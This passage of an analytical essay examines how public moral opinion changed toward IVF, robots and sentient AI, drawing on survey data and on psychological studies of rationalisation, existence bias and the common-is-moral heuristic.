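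Approval of IVF in Australia was already 77% in 1981, a year after the country achieved the world's third IVF pregnancy. It fell by about eight points within a year, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce with 1,000 people in each survey. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the cause was bad publicity, for example about discarding spare embryos. The first successful births therefore did not prevent IVF from losing support once people learned more about how clinics worked.

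Support later recovered and reached 86% in 2001. Across several surveys, approval averaged 74.8% between July 1982 and January 1997 and 85.6% between October 2000 and November 2001. Kovacs and colleagues link the rise to frequent media discussion and to the growing number of IVF children, who by then made up nearly 2% of Australian births. Both explanations are plausible, but the surveys included no question about whether respondents knew anyone who had used IVF.

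Cohort replacement may also have contributed. In 1978, Gallup found that 71% of Americans under 30 favoured IVF, but only 47% of those aged 50 or over did. In May 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it morally wrong. If nobody had changed their mind after 1978, and every later generation had matched the under-30s of that year, overall approval would have risen from 60% to about 71% as older people died, which is half of the 22-point difference. The calculation is only a rough guide, because favouring an operation is not quite the same as calling it morally acceptable, and Gallup's annual survey of moral issues did not include IVF until 2024.

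### Why some extensions gained support faster

The Australian surveys also covered uses of the technology beyond helping a married couple with their own egg and sperm.

| Practice | Approval in the earlier survey | Approval in the later survey |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertile married couples | 77% (1981) | 86% (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45% (1982) | 65% (1993) |
| Surrogacy | 32%, payment not mentioned (1982) | 30% if commercial, 53% if altruistic (1993) |
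| Donor sperm for single women | 18% (1993) | 38% (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% (1993) | 31% (2000) |

Which practice gained approval fastest depends partly on the measure. Approval of donor sperm for lesbian women rose by 24 points in seven years, while approval of IVF for married couples rose by 9 points in twenty years, though it had only 23 points left to gain. One way to allow for this limit is to compare odds, the number of people who approve divided by the number who do not. Between the two periods that Kovacs and colleagues averaged, the odds of approving of IVF for married couples doubled, from about 3 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The odds for lesbian women's use of donor sperm rose sixfold, with a 95% interval of 3 to 11. Yet the share of people who did not approve fell by 43% for married couples (from 25.2% to 14.4%) and by only 26% for lesbian women (from 93% to 69%).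 Most people still did not approve of lesbian women using donor sperm, even though this use had the largest gain in points.

People also had different objections to each use. The birth of a healthy child can ease the worry that IVF causes birth defects, but it doesn't settle who should become a parent or whether a woman should be paid to carry a baby. People who know a technique well can still object to some of its uses. In early 1985, researchers surveyed patients, partners, donors and staff at ten English clinics that offered donor insemination. Only 43% would offer it to unmarried couples and 19% to homosexual women, the Office of Technology Assessment reports. The later rise in Australian approval of lesbian women using donor sperm probably owed more to changing views of gay people than of sperm donation, though the surveys did not test this.

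The surrogacy figures are harder to compare because the question changed. In 1982 it described a woman who would carry another couple's embryo and give them the baby, without saying whether she would be paid. The 1993 survey asked about commercial and altruistic surrogacy separately. Comparing both results with the 1982 figure, Kovacs and colleagues conclude that approval of commercial surrogacy did not change significantly while approval of altruistic surrogacy rose. But some people who approved in 1982 may have assumed that the woman would not be paid. If so, support for commercial surrogacy may have fallen.

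Between 1982 and 1993, the share of people undecided about embryo donation fell from 25% to 5%. Disapproval stayed at 30%, so approval rose by the same 20 points. The share undecided about surrogacy also fell, from 24% to 11%, but approval hardly changed. Disapproval of surrogacy was 44% in 1982, and disapproval of commercial surrogacy was 59% in 1993. As these practices became better known, more people formed an opinion, but not always a favourable one.

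As with chimeras, approval depends on the purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Favor Surrogacy, but Not for Convenience, Survey Finds* describes a 1987 poll of 1,002 American adults in which 15% approved of surrogacy in any circumstances, 43% only in certain ones, and 32% in none. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed it for convenience alone. Harris had likewise found in 1978 that most women wanted IVF to be a last resort.

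People may accept a practice for others without wanting it for themselves. In Harris's survey, 49% of the women would let couples use donor sperm, but only 22% would consider using it themselves, and 72% would not. Later European opinion appears more relaxed. In *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology*, a survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, respondents were generally favourable to sperm and egg donation and to IVF for families with different lifestyles. They also overestimated how often IVF succeeds, which may explain part of their support.

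### Approving of IVF and dividing over its embryos

Americans are much more divided over destroying unused embryos than over IVF itself. In 2024 Gallup found that 82% of Americans thought IVF was morally acceptable, but only 49% thought the same of destroying frozen IVF embryos, and 43% thought it was wrong. Since 82% and 43% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of adults must have accepted IVF but thought destroying the embryos was wrong.

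Americans were already divided over discarding embryos when IVF began. In 1978, 45% of the women in Harris's survey would have allowed doctors to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, while 40% would not. Among Catholics, 39% would have allowed it and 48% would not. Since 85% of women wanted IVF to be available to married couples, at least a quarter must again have supported access to IVF but opposed discarding embryos. The questions differed and Harris interviewed only women, so the match with the later figures is partly a coincidence. Still, there is no sign that 46 years of IVF brought Americans much closer to agreement about discarding embryos, even as support for the treatment grew.

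Philosophers and theologians disagreed from the beginning about whether the two judgments are compatible. The theologian Paul Ramsey argued that anyone who believes an individual human life begins before birth must reject IVF altogether, because the physician has to be willing to discard embryos or fetuses that develop badly. In a paper for the Ethics Advisory Board, the ethicist LeRoy Walters suggested that doctors could avoid much of the problem by fertilising one egg at a time and freezing the others unfertilised, although they would probably still discard embryos with genetic abnormalities. On this view, a person can consistently approve of IVF and object to how most clinics carry it out. Couples could also donate spare embryos to other couples, which most Australians approved of by 1993.

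Live Action, an American anti-abortion group, attributes the difference to public confusion, because it believes IVF destroys embryos at a higher rate than abortion does. Some people probably do not know how many embryos clinics discard. But Gallup asked about IVF and the destruction of embryos in the same survey, and described the embryos as products of IVF, so ignorance of the connection is unlikely to explain all of the difference. It seems more likely that the word "IVF" makes people think of a couple and their baby, while a question about frozen embryos makes them think of the embryos.

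In February 2024 the two moral judgments came into conflict. After the Alabama ruling on the status of frozen embryos, IVF providers in the state stopped services for fear of liability if embryos were destroyed. Within weeks the state passed a law exempting providers from criminal prosecution, and clinics could reopen. At the time, four states, including Alabama, had laws protecting embryos, and legislators in 12 others had introduced similar bills.

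National opinion contains the same tension. Gallup found that 43% of adults, including 64% of Republicans, favoured giving embryos some legal protection, while 51% of adults were opposed. But two months later, AP-NORC found that about 6 in 10 adults, including 56% of Republicans, wanted to protect access to IVF. Many voters apparently want both embryo protection and access to IVF, and politicians have an incentive to promise both as long as no court makes them choose.

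Organised religious opposition has also spread. The Catholic Church had opposed IVF since the 1950s, according to Time's *To Fool or Not With Mother Nature*, but in August 1978 American Catholics favoured the operation by 56% to 32%. In 2024 Southern Baptists were considering a resolution critical of IVF, the Illinois Baptist reported alongside Gallup's results. Churchgoers were again more favourable than these institutions. Among people who attended services every week, 63% called IVF morally acceptable, compared with 91% of those who seldom or never attended. In 1978, 51% of people who had been to church in the previous week favoured IVF, compared with 65% of everyone else. The groups in the two years are not identical, but acceptance seems to have grown in both, and considerably more among people who rarely go to church.

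## Familiarity without acceptance in the case of robots and chatbots

IVF gained support as it became an ordinary part of medicine. Robots and chatbots have become familiar much faster, but opinion of them has mostly become less favorable. Europeans' general view of robots worsened between 2012 and 2017, as cleaning robots and simple toy robots were reaching the mass market. Americans' moral concern for sentient AI fell between 2021 and 2026, when millions of people began talking to chatbots.

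### European attitudes to robots

The European evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed its results from March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. Each time, interviewers questioned a new sample of nearly 27,000 people aged 15 or over, face to face, in 27 countries, for a total of 80,396 people. They described a robot to every participant as a machine that can help people without constant guidance, for example on a factory floor, as a cleaner or in a search after a disaster.

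Respondents then said how positively they viewed robots, whether robots were good for society because they help people, and whether robots were necessary for work too hard or dangerous for humans. Gnambs and Appel combined the three answers into a score from 0 to 9. Eurobarometer respondents also rated how comfortable they would feel with particular uses of robots, again from 0 to 9.

| Average score (0 to 9) | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
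|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot performing an operation on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Robots helping elderly or infirm people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 |

The general score fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and comfort with robots at work fell by 0.30. These are modest changes for individuals. If one person from 2012 and one from 2017 were picked at random, the person from 2012 would have the more favourable general view about 56% of the time. But the samples are so large that chance is not a plausible explanation for the declines. Gnambs and Appel also checked that the three general questions related to one another in much the same way in every year and country, which makes the scores easier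 to compare.

Almost all of the fall in comfort with robots at work came after December 2014. People were still more comfortable with a robot at work than with the other uses, although comfort with robotic surgery and driverless cars rose slightly from a low starting point. Europeans' general attitudes to robots also became less favourable, but the change varied by country. The general score fell by 0.41 standard deviations in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark, though both were still well above the European average in 2017, and it hardly changed in Italy or Portugal.

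Cohort replacement explains almost none of this decline. After Gnambs and Appel controlled for sex, education and employment, a ten-year difference in age was associated with a difference of only 0.01 points in the general score, while the score fell by 0.44 points between 2012 and 2017. Many people must have changed their minds, but each survey sampled different people, so we can't tell which ones did.

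### How experience and average opinion can move apart

Citing earlier research, Gnambs and Appel expected people to rate robots more highly once they had used them and found them helpful. The average rating fell as robots spread. This can happen even if people with experience of robots are more favourable than others in every survey.

Suppose people who have used a robot rate robots one point more favourably than people who have not, and the share of users rises from 10% to 20%. This increase would raise the average rating by only 0.1 points. If bad news about automation lowered everyone's rating by 0.5 points over the same period, the average would fall by 0.4, about as much as it did in Europe, even though users would still rate robots one point higher than non-users.

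The gap between users and non-users may not come from experience either, because people who like robots probably buy them first. When moderately keen people buy them later, average enthusiasm can fall in both groups without anyone changing their mind, because the new users are less keen than the early buyers but keener than the remaining non-users. But the overall average would stay the same, so this sorting cannot explain the European decline.

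Gnambs and Appel did not compare users with non-users, so the size of these effects is unknown. They suggest that a technology with both benefits and drawbacks may be attractive from a distance, and that the drawbacks weigh more heavily as it comes closer. They also point to news coverage of robots replacing workers, which would fit the sharp fall in comfort with robots at work after 2014, but they did not measure what respondents had read or seen. Contrary to their prediction, countries with more unemployment had slightly more favourable views of robots, which fits poorly with a simple fear of unemployment.

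People's experience may also have been with the wrong kind of robot. Most people picture something humanlike when they think of a robot, but few had encountered one like that by 2017. Owning a robot vacuum cleaner may do little to change someone's view of humanoid robots.

A later Eurobarometer is more positive, but it does not show that opinion of robots has recovered. According to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), more than 60% of Europeans have a positive view of robots and AI at work, and over 70% think they improve productivity. This result covers robots and AI together, while the earlier surveys asked how comfortable respondents would be with a robot assisting them personally. Even after the earlier decline, the average view of robots in 2017 was still more positive than negative, so a favourable majority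 does not imply a recovery. Finding out whether opinion has recovered would require repeating the old questions with the old description of a robot.

### Five American surveys on sentient AI

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks Americans what people would owe to an AI that could feel. It is run by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. The Institute put the same 86 questions to 1,232 adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. It drew a new sample each time and matched it to the census.

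The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) contains the latest results but gives percentages only for 2021 and 2026. The table also includes figures from the Institute's other reports and from press coverage of the 2026 survey.

| Percentage who agreed | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 75 | 71 | – | 64 |
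| Society should develop welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59 | – | – | 51 |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | – | 38 | – | 31 |
| Some AIs are already sentient | 18 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| There should be a ban on developing sentient AI | 58 | 62 | 66 | 69 |

In 2021, moral concern for AI was higher than the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 results from spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, with those from 2021 and found that only nine had changed significantly. People felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in existing systems (especially the ability to think analytically), and thought sentient AI more likely within a century. Support for treating AI with respect and for AI welfare standards fell, but the declines were not statistically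 significant.

With 93 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, four or five would look significant by chance even if opinion had not changed. The researchers therefore applied a stricter test. Taken alone, the fall in agreement about respect from 75% to 71% has a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 7.6 points. This is a marginal result, the kind that a stricter test is meant to screen out. But the later surveys suggest that the fall was probably the start of a real decline.

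The share of people who thought AI had emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but had returned to its 2021 level by 2026. Americans also felt less socially connected to AI. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose in every survey for which the Institute's reports give a figure. *Public Opinion on AI Safety: AIMS 2023 and 2021 Summary* also reports 69% support in 2023, which would suggest no change since then. That higher figure probably comes from a supplementary survey the Institute ran the same year, so it should not be compared directly with the 2026 result.

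*Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that the share of respondents who expected sentient AI to harm humans rose from 69% in 2021 to 82% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 37% thought sentient AI belonged in humanity's "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count morally, and 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans.

### How firm the changes are

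The fall in agreement about respect is much too large to be sampling error. For 75% of 1,232 people and 64% of 1,344, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ (0.75 × 0.25)/1,232 + (0.64 × 0.36)/1,344 ] ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The fall of 11 points therefore has a 95% interval of about 7.5 to 14.5 points. Weighting the answers to match the census makes a survey slightly less precise. In 2024 it had the same effect as losing 7% of the respondents, and a similar loss in 2021 and 2026 would widen the interval to about 7.3 to 14.7.

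Support for welfare standards fell by 8 points, with an interval of about 4 to 12 points. Belief that some AIs are already sentient fell by one point, from 18% to 17%, with an interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. This belief may have changed slightly, but there is no sign of a large shift in either direction.

Cohort replacement is too slow to explain most of the fall in agreement about respect. If 8% of adults were replaced in five years, agreement would drop by at most 8 points, and by that much only if everyone who left had agreed and no newcomer did.

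The percentages leave out respondents who chose "no opinion". A figure of 64% therefore means 64% of those who took a side, and it can change when undecided people pick one, even if nobody changes sides. As the debate over chimeras showed, many people have no settled view of an unfamiliar entity. Some of those who had no opinion about sentient AI in 2021 may since have formed an unfavourable one.

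### A hypothetical sentient AI and the chatbots people use

The AIMS questions about respect and welfare standards concern what people would owe to an AI if it were sentient, so a respondent can agree with them and still be certain that ChatGPT feels nothing. In principle, doubts about whether today's chatbots are sentient should not affect the answers.

When asked about sentient AI, respondents may be picturing the AI tools they already know. Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, thinks that people are reacting against the moral inclusion of sentient AI "as if they were already here". One respondent in 2026 objected to the question's premise, writing that "AI tools are non-living tools". People asked to imagine a sentient AI in 2021 had mostly science fiction to draw on, but by 2026 they could think of a customer service bot or a program that threatened their job. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder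 of the Institute, told Gault that opinions were changing because AI was "no longer just science fiction". If so, part of the decline reflects a change in what respondents picture, and is weaker evidence of a change in their belief that feeling beings deserve concern.

AIMS also includes questions about particular kinds of AI, such as companion robots, personal assistants and language programs. In 2023, concern for animal-like companion robots rose significantly and concern for several other kinds rose slightly, although support for respect and welfare standards was slipping. The Institute was referring to these questions about particular kinds of AI when it described "moral concern" as increasing between 2021 and 2023.

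Beliefs about whether AI is already sentient also depend on which AI people are asked about. In 2023, 20% of respondents thought some AI was already sentient, but only 10% thought ChatGPT was. Some of those who believed that an AI other than ChatGPT was sentient may have been thinking of secret laboratory systems, or of AI in general with no example in mind.

Agreement that sentient AI deserves respect is also weaker evidence that people grant it moral status than it appears. One respondent wanted people to treat humans, animals and AI fairly because doing so "promotes a more responsible and compassionate society", which is a reason to be polite to machines for the sake of other people. Only 37% of respondents put sentient AI in the moral circle, while 64% thought it deserved respect. Since 85% thought it should be subservient, at least about half of those with an opinion must have wanted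 it to be both respected and subservient. Similarly, the children who met Robovie wanted to protect the robot from harm but accepted that people could buy and sell it.

### A warning about online samples

Many studies of attitudes to AI recruit participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In 2024 the Sentience Institute compared the regular AIMS sample of 1,099 people with 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The two groups gave significantly different answers to 82% of the questions (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

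| | Regular AIMS sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Believe it does not exist | 45% | 64% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Own an AI or robotic device | 29% | 43% |

The gap between the regular and Prolific samples in support for a ban has a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points, so it could be as large as the rise in support between 2021 and 2026. Comparing the 58% support in 2021 with the 57% on Prolific in 2024 would suggest that nothing had changed, although support in the regular sample had risen by 8 points.

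Prolific users also had less moral concern for AI and felt less threatened by it. Their greater experience of AI does not explain the lower concern, because people with more exposure to stories, news and products involving AI tended to have more concern. The characteristics that Pauketat and colleagues examined, including age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI, explained only about 4% of the gap in concern. Researchers therefore cannot correct a Prolific sample simply by reweighting it to match the population on these characteristics.

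The result also resembles the puzzle about robots. Individuals with more exposure tend to be more concerned, but the more exposed group was less concerned overall. Based on the individual pattern, one would have expected concern to rise as chatbots spread through the population, but AIMS found that it fell.

### What AI researchers and the public believe

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults the same questions in May 2024. They told respondents that an AI has subjective experience if it perceives or feels things from its own point of view, for example by seeing, hearing, or feeling pleasure or pain. This definition is broader than the usual sense of sentience because it includes an AI that can see but can't feel pleasure or pain.

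| Median estimate of the chance that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Researchers and the public mostly agreed about the timing, but the public was more inclined to think that AI would never have experiences. For the present day, the average estimate was 12% among researchers and 16% among the public, much higher than the medians, because a minority gave high estimates. A minority of firm believers would also explain why about one in six AIMS respondents said sentient AI already existed, even though a typical member of the public put the chance at 5%.

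Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming's 2024 study found that most Americans attributed some consciousness to chatbots. Dreksler and colleagues cite it among work suggesting that people may attribute more mental states to AI as they use it more. The later AIMS results do not show such a rise across the population, at least up to 2026.

Dreksler and colleagues found much less support for a ban than AIMS did in the same year. In their survey, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Part of the difference arises because AIMS leaves out people with no opinion. Leaving out everyone who took neither side in the other survey would raise its support to 43%, still far below the 66% in AIMS. The wording probably matters too, because 41% agreed, and 31% disagreed, that developers should never choose to build such systems. Some people may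 want developers to hold back without wanting a law that forces them to.

Researchers were more opposed to restrictions than the public. Two thirds rejected a government ban, and only 17% thought developers should never build AI with subjective experience. But 68% of researchers and 85% of the public wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place against possible harms. The survey statement did not specify whether the harms were to people or to the AI, so agreement with it is not evidence of concern for AI welfare.

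The groups agreed more on moral questions. Both were divided over whether society should protect the welfare of such an AI for its own sake. Support for doing so was well below support for protecting animals or the environment, and nearer to support for protecting businesses. On average, they wanted to be about 60% confident that an AI had experiences before giving it some moral consideration, which was much higher than either group's estimate for the AI of 2024.

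### What weeks of conversation change

Chatbot use has grown quickly. In late 2024, 29% of the regular AIMS sample reported ever having a conversation with a robot or AI. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) describe relationship advice as an increasingly popular use of language models. Surveys cannot easily show how such conversations affect people's beliefs, because people who see a mind in a chatbot may be more likely to keep talking to it.

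Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found signs that wanting company affects how humanlike a chatbot seems to people. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 78 people who completed the chatbot task, those who wanted company more at the start later attributed more humanlike qualities to Replika, including consciousness (a correlation of 0.40, with an interval of about 0.2 to 0.6). Loneliness made no clear difference. Participants attributed some mental qualities even to the word games. The researchers first measured these attributions on day 7, so the results cannot show whether the first week of conversation raised or lowered them. They also did not report a test of whether Replika users' views changed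 after that.

The most informative trial ran in Britain from April to June 2025. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 adults in a month of short conversations with an AI, one every weekday. The researchers modified an openly available language model, Llama 3.1, by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of numbers in its internal activity as it produced text. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, more personal and more likely to seek a relationship, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned participants to five settings from −1 to +1, where 0 was the unmodified model.

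At the end of the month, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions rated AI assistants 11 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how conscious they seemed. They scored only 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, has emotions and is aware of itself. A chatbot's manner therefore affected how conscious AI seemed more than it affected what people believed about AI. Most participants still believed that AI was not truly conscious. Talking about emotional subjects instead of politics also made AI seem 5.4 points more conscious, and giving the model a memory of earlier conversations added 4.5 points.

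Kirk and colleagues did not ask participants about AI consciousness at the start of their trial. The trial therefore shows that people who used a warm AI for a month ended up with different beliefs from people who used a cold one, but not whether using AI raises belief in its consciousness overall. The warm versions may have raised that belief, the cold versions may have lowered it, or both.

In a separate study by the same researchers, 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered the questions about a month later. The AI's warmth made no significant difference to their beliefs about whether AI is conscious (0.9 points). The researchers conclude that repeated conversations are needed to change these beliefs. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Also, people in the month-long study answered straight after their last conversation, when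 the experience was fresh, whereas those in the single-session study had gone about a month without talking to the study's AI.

Repeated use also changed how much people enjoyed the AI. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had come to enjoy the first kind less and the second kind more. Yet each week participants felt sadder that their conversations were over, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Someone can therefore become attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, and a survey question about general approval would miss the difference.

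Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people ask an AI for advice about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants' perceptions of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on whether the AI had personal information about them. However, all participants used an AI, so the study had no comparison group without one.

People's first impressions of a new chatbot may partly come from one they already use. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a four-week study, people who already had an AI companion tried an unfamiliar chatbot. At first they carried over their perceptions of their own companion. In the second week, the gap between their ratings of the two widened significantly on 16 of 22 measures. Answers about "AI" in a national survey may likewise depend on which chatbot respondents know best, and may change if they switch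 to another.

The British trial may help explain why belief in sentient AI has stayed level in AIMS even though chatbots have become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a warmth setting of 0.28 in their experiment. The warm versions had an average setting of 0.75 and the cold ones −0.75, so the 4.9-point difference in belief corresponds to about 3.3 points for each unit of warmth. At that rate, moving from the unmodified model to a setting of 0.28 would raise belief by about 0.9 points out of 100, even among people who talked to the AI every weekday for a month. This is a rough estimate from British data, and AIMS surveys Americans with a yes-or-no question instead of a scale. But an effect of that size, limited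 to regular users, would be far too small for a survey of about 1,000 people to detect.

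## What moves moral opinion about new things

Public approval of IVF grew after it came into use, but people continued to condemn human cloning, which never did. Opinion turned against robots and chatbots after they were introduced. Psychologists and sociologists have proposed several causes for such changes. People may learn something relevant, follow a mental shortcut, hear a better argument or feel threatened. Public opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Experimenters can study most of these causes separately, but a new technology usually triggers several at once.

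### Learning from evidence

In 1978 most American women wanted to prohibit IVF until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects. Each healthy child born through IVF then gave them a reason to drop the objection. This kind of learning is not a bias, because the new information bears directly on what people were worried about.

A single healthy birth is weak evidence, though. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that IVF causes serious defects in 30% of babies or in 3%. One healthy baby lowers the probability of the worse figure only from 50% to 42%, since a healthy baby was likely either way. Ten healthy babies in a row lower it to about 4%. Evidence can therefore explain approval that grows as births accumulate, but it explains a large jump after the birth of Louise Brown less well, unless people had doubted that IVF could produce a normal child at all.

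People may also respond more to evidence that an accepted thing is harmful than to evidence that a condemned thing is safer than they thought. Hamrak and Simonovits (2026), in *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, told some of 3,037 Americans how harmful experts consider a particular drug. Most people underestimate the harms of alcohol, and those who saw the expert rating were 17.7 percentage points less likely to want it legal. For tobacco the drop was 12.9 points. People overestimate the harms of MDMA (ecstasy) by about as much as they underestimate those of alcohol, yet learning the expert rating hardly changed their views on legalising it. The same was true of LSD, cocaine and cannabis. If people judge new technologies the same way, reassuring safety data would help a technology they already accept more than one they condemn.

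### Adjusting to what has become real

In this research, rationalisation means seeing an unwelcome situation more favourably because it has become real. Unlike learning, it requires no new information. The psychologist Kristin Laurin tested the idea in three field studies for *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), each timed around the day an expected change took place.

Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before a ban on plastic water bottles took effect in 2014 and 50 others the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The second group was more positive about the ban. With so few people, the margin of error on the difference is nearly half a standard deviation in either direction, and Laurin treated the study as preliminary.

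The second study involved 248 smokers in Ontario, where a law was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. All had already estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. About half answered again two days before the law took effect and gave much the same estimates. The rest answered two days after it took effect and said they had smoked there less than they had first reported. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* presents the lower estimates as a way of making the law seem less of a burden. Some smokers may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal.

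The third study is the most informative because Laurin questioned the same 621 Americans three times, once in December 2016, once shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and once within three days after it. After the inauguration, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about Trump's presidency as to have become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who disliked Trump's performance at the inauguration and those who said they had learned nothing new.

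According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, people rationalise mainly when they see a situation as certain and inescapable. Laurin therefore generalises too far in concluding that polls taken before a change overestimate the opposition that will follow it. Laurin et al. had earlier contrasted rationalisation with reactance, the tendency to resent a restriction and try to win back the lost freedom. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, but the court's decision on same-sex marriage had less effect on opinion.

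The theory fits some novel entities better than others. Nobody has to use IVF, so its opponents have less to reconcile themselves to than smokers did. A robot that an employer brings into a warehouse is harder for the workers there to avoid.

### Existence and long standing

People also tend to assume that whatever exists is good (existence bias) and that whatever has existed longer is better (longevity bias). Unlike rationalisation, which requires something unwelcome, these biases work as rules of thumb even when people have nothing at stake.

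*Longer is Better?* describes five experiments by Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall. In one, participants read about acupuncture, and the longer they believed people had practised it, the better they thought it was. This could be a sensible way to judge a treatment, since useless ones may be abandoned, so the researchers also tested things whose age should not matter. In the last experiment, everyone tasted the same chocolate, but half were told that the brand had been on sale for 3 years and half that it had been on sale for 73. The group told 73 years liked the taste more, and nobody in either group mentioned the brand's age as a reason.

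One explanation is that people demand more justification for a change than for the status quo. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification*, combined seven comparisons with 535 participants and found that people set a standard 0.69 standard deviations higher for change, a fairly large effect. People with a larger gap between the two standards also preferred the status quo more strongly (a correlation of 0.39). Kass made a similar demand explicitly when he placed the burden of proof on anyone who would dismiss the repugnance of cloning.

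*The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) tested the idea on technology in four studies with 2,454 people. In one, participants rated an unfamiliar technology more favourably if its description dated it to before they were born. In the other three, people's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted how they felt about it. If this holds for chatbots, people born after 2022 will find them more acceptable than their parents do, and opinion will improve as that generation grows up.

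*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change favoured common or long-standing things, while people who welcome change preferred new or rare ones.

The largest estimates of a preference for the status quo come from the other half of Hamrak and Simonovits's work. They asked 2,016 Americans whether 13 real drugs should be legal, and also asked about invented drugs with randomly chosen properties, such as how much physical harm they do. They used the answers about invented drugs to estimate how much support each real drug would have if people knew only its properties. Alcohol, tobacco and aspirin had between 24 and 62 points more support than estimated, while psilocybin, LSD, heroin, cocaine and MDMA had between 8 and 19 points less.

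Hamrak and Simonovits attribute these gaps to the law's effect on opinion. When a drug is illegal, most people know it only from news about crime and addiction, which makes the ban look right. A ban on human cloning could work the same way, because nobody would ever meet a cloned child. But the gaps probably overstate the effect of legality. People know things about real alcohol that a list of harms leaves out, such as what it is like to share a bottle of wine over dinner, and the method counts any influence of that knowledge as bias.

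### Common behaviour

How common a practice is affects moral opinion separately from how long it has existed, since a practice can exist for years and remain rare, as IVF did at first. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which people judged a behaviour morally better the more common it appeared to be. Björn Lindström suggested to Karolinska Institutet (2017) that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

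Psychologists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what people generally do, from an injunctive norm, which is what people generally approve of. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) varied the descriptive norm and measured the injunctive norm in six studies with 2,671 participants. Learning how common a behaviour was changed both people's beliefs about what others approve of and their own moral judgments. Some of this change may be reasonable. If millions of families have used IVF without obvious harm, that is some evidence that IVF is safe.

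*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* analyses survey answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries. They rated how common and how justifiable they thought eight behaviours were, including tax cheating and casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more common tended to find it more justifiable, but this may be because people who cheat on their taxes, for example, like to believe that everyone does.

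The link between commonness and acceptance was stronger among less religious people, perhaps because they are less likely to take moral guidance from a church. Americans' acceptance of IVF also seems to have grown considerably more among people who rarely attend religious services, but religious objections to IVF would produce the same difference even if commonness had no effect.

### Repeated news of the same wrong

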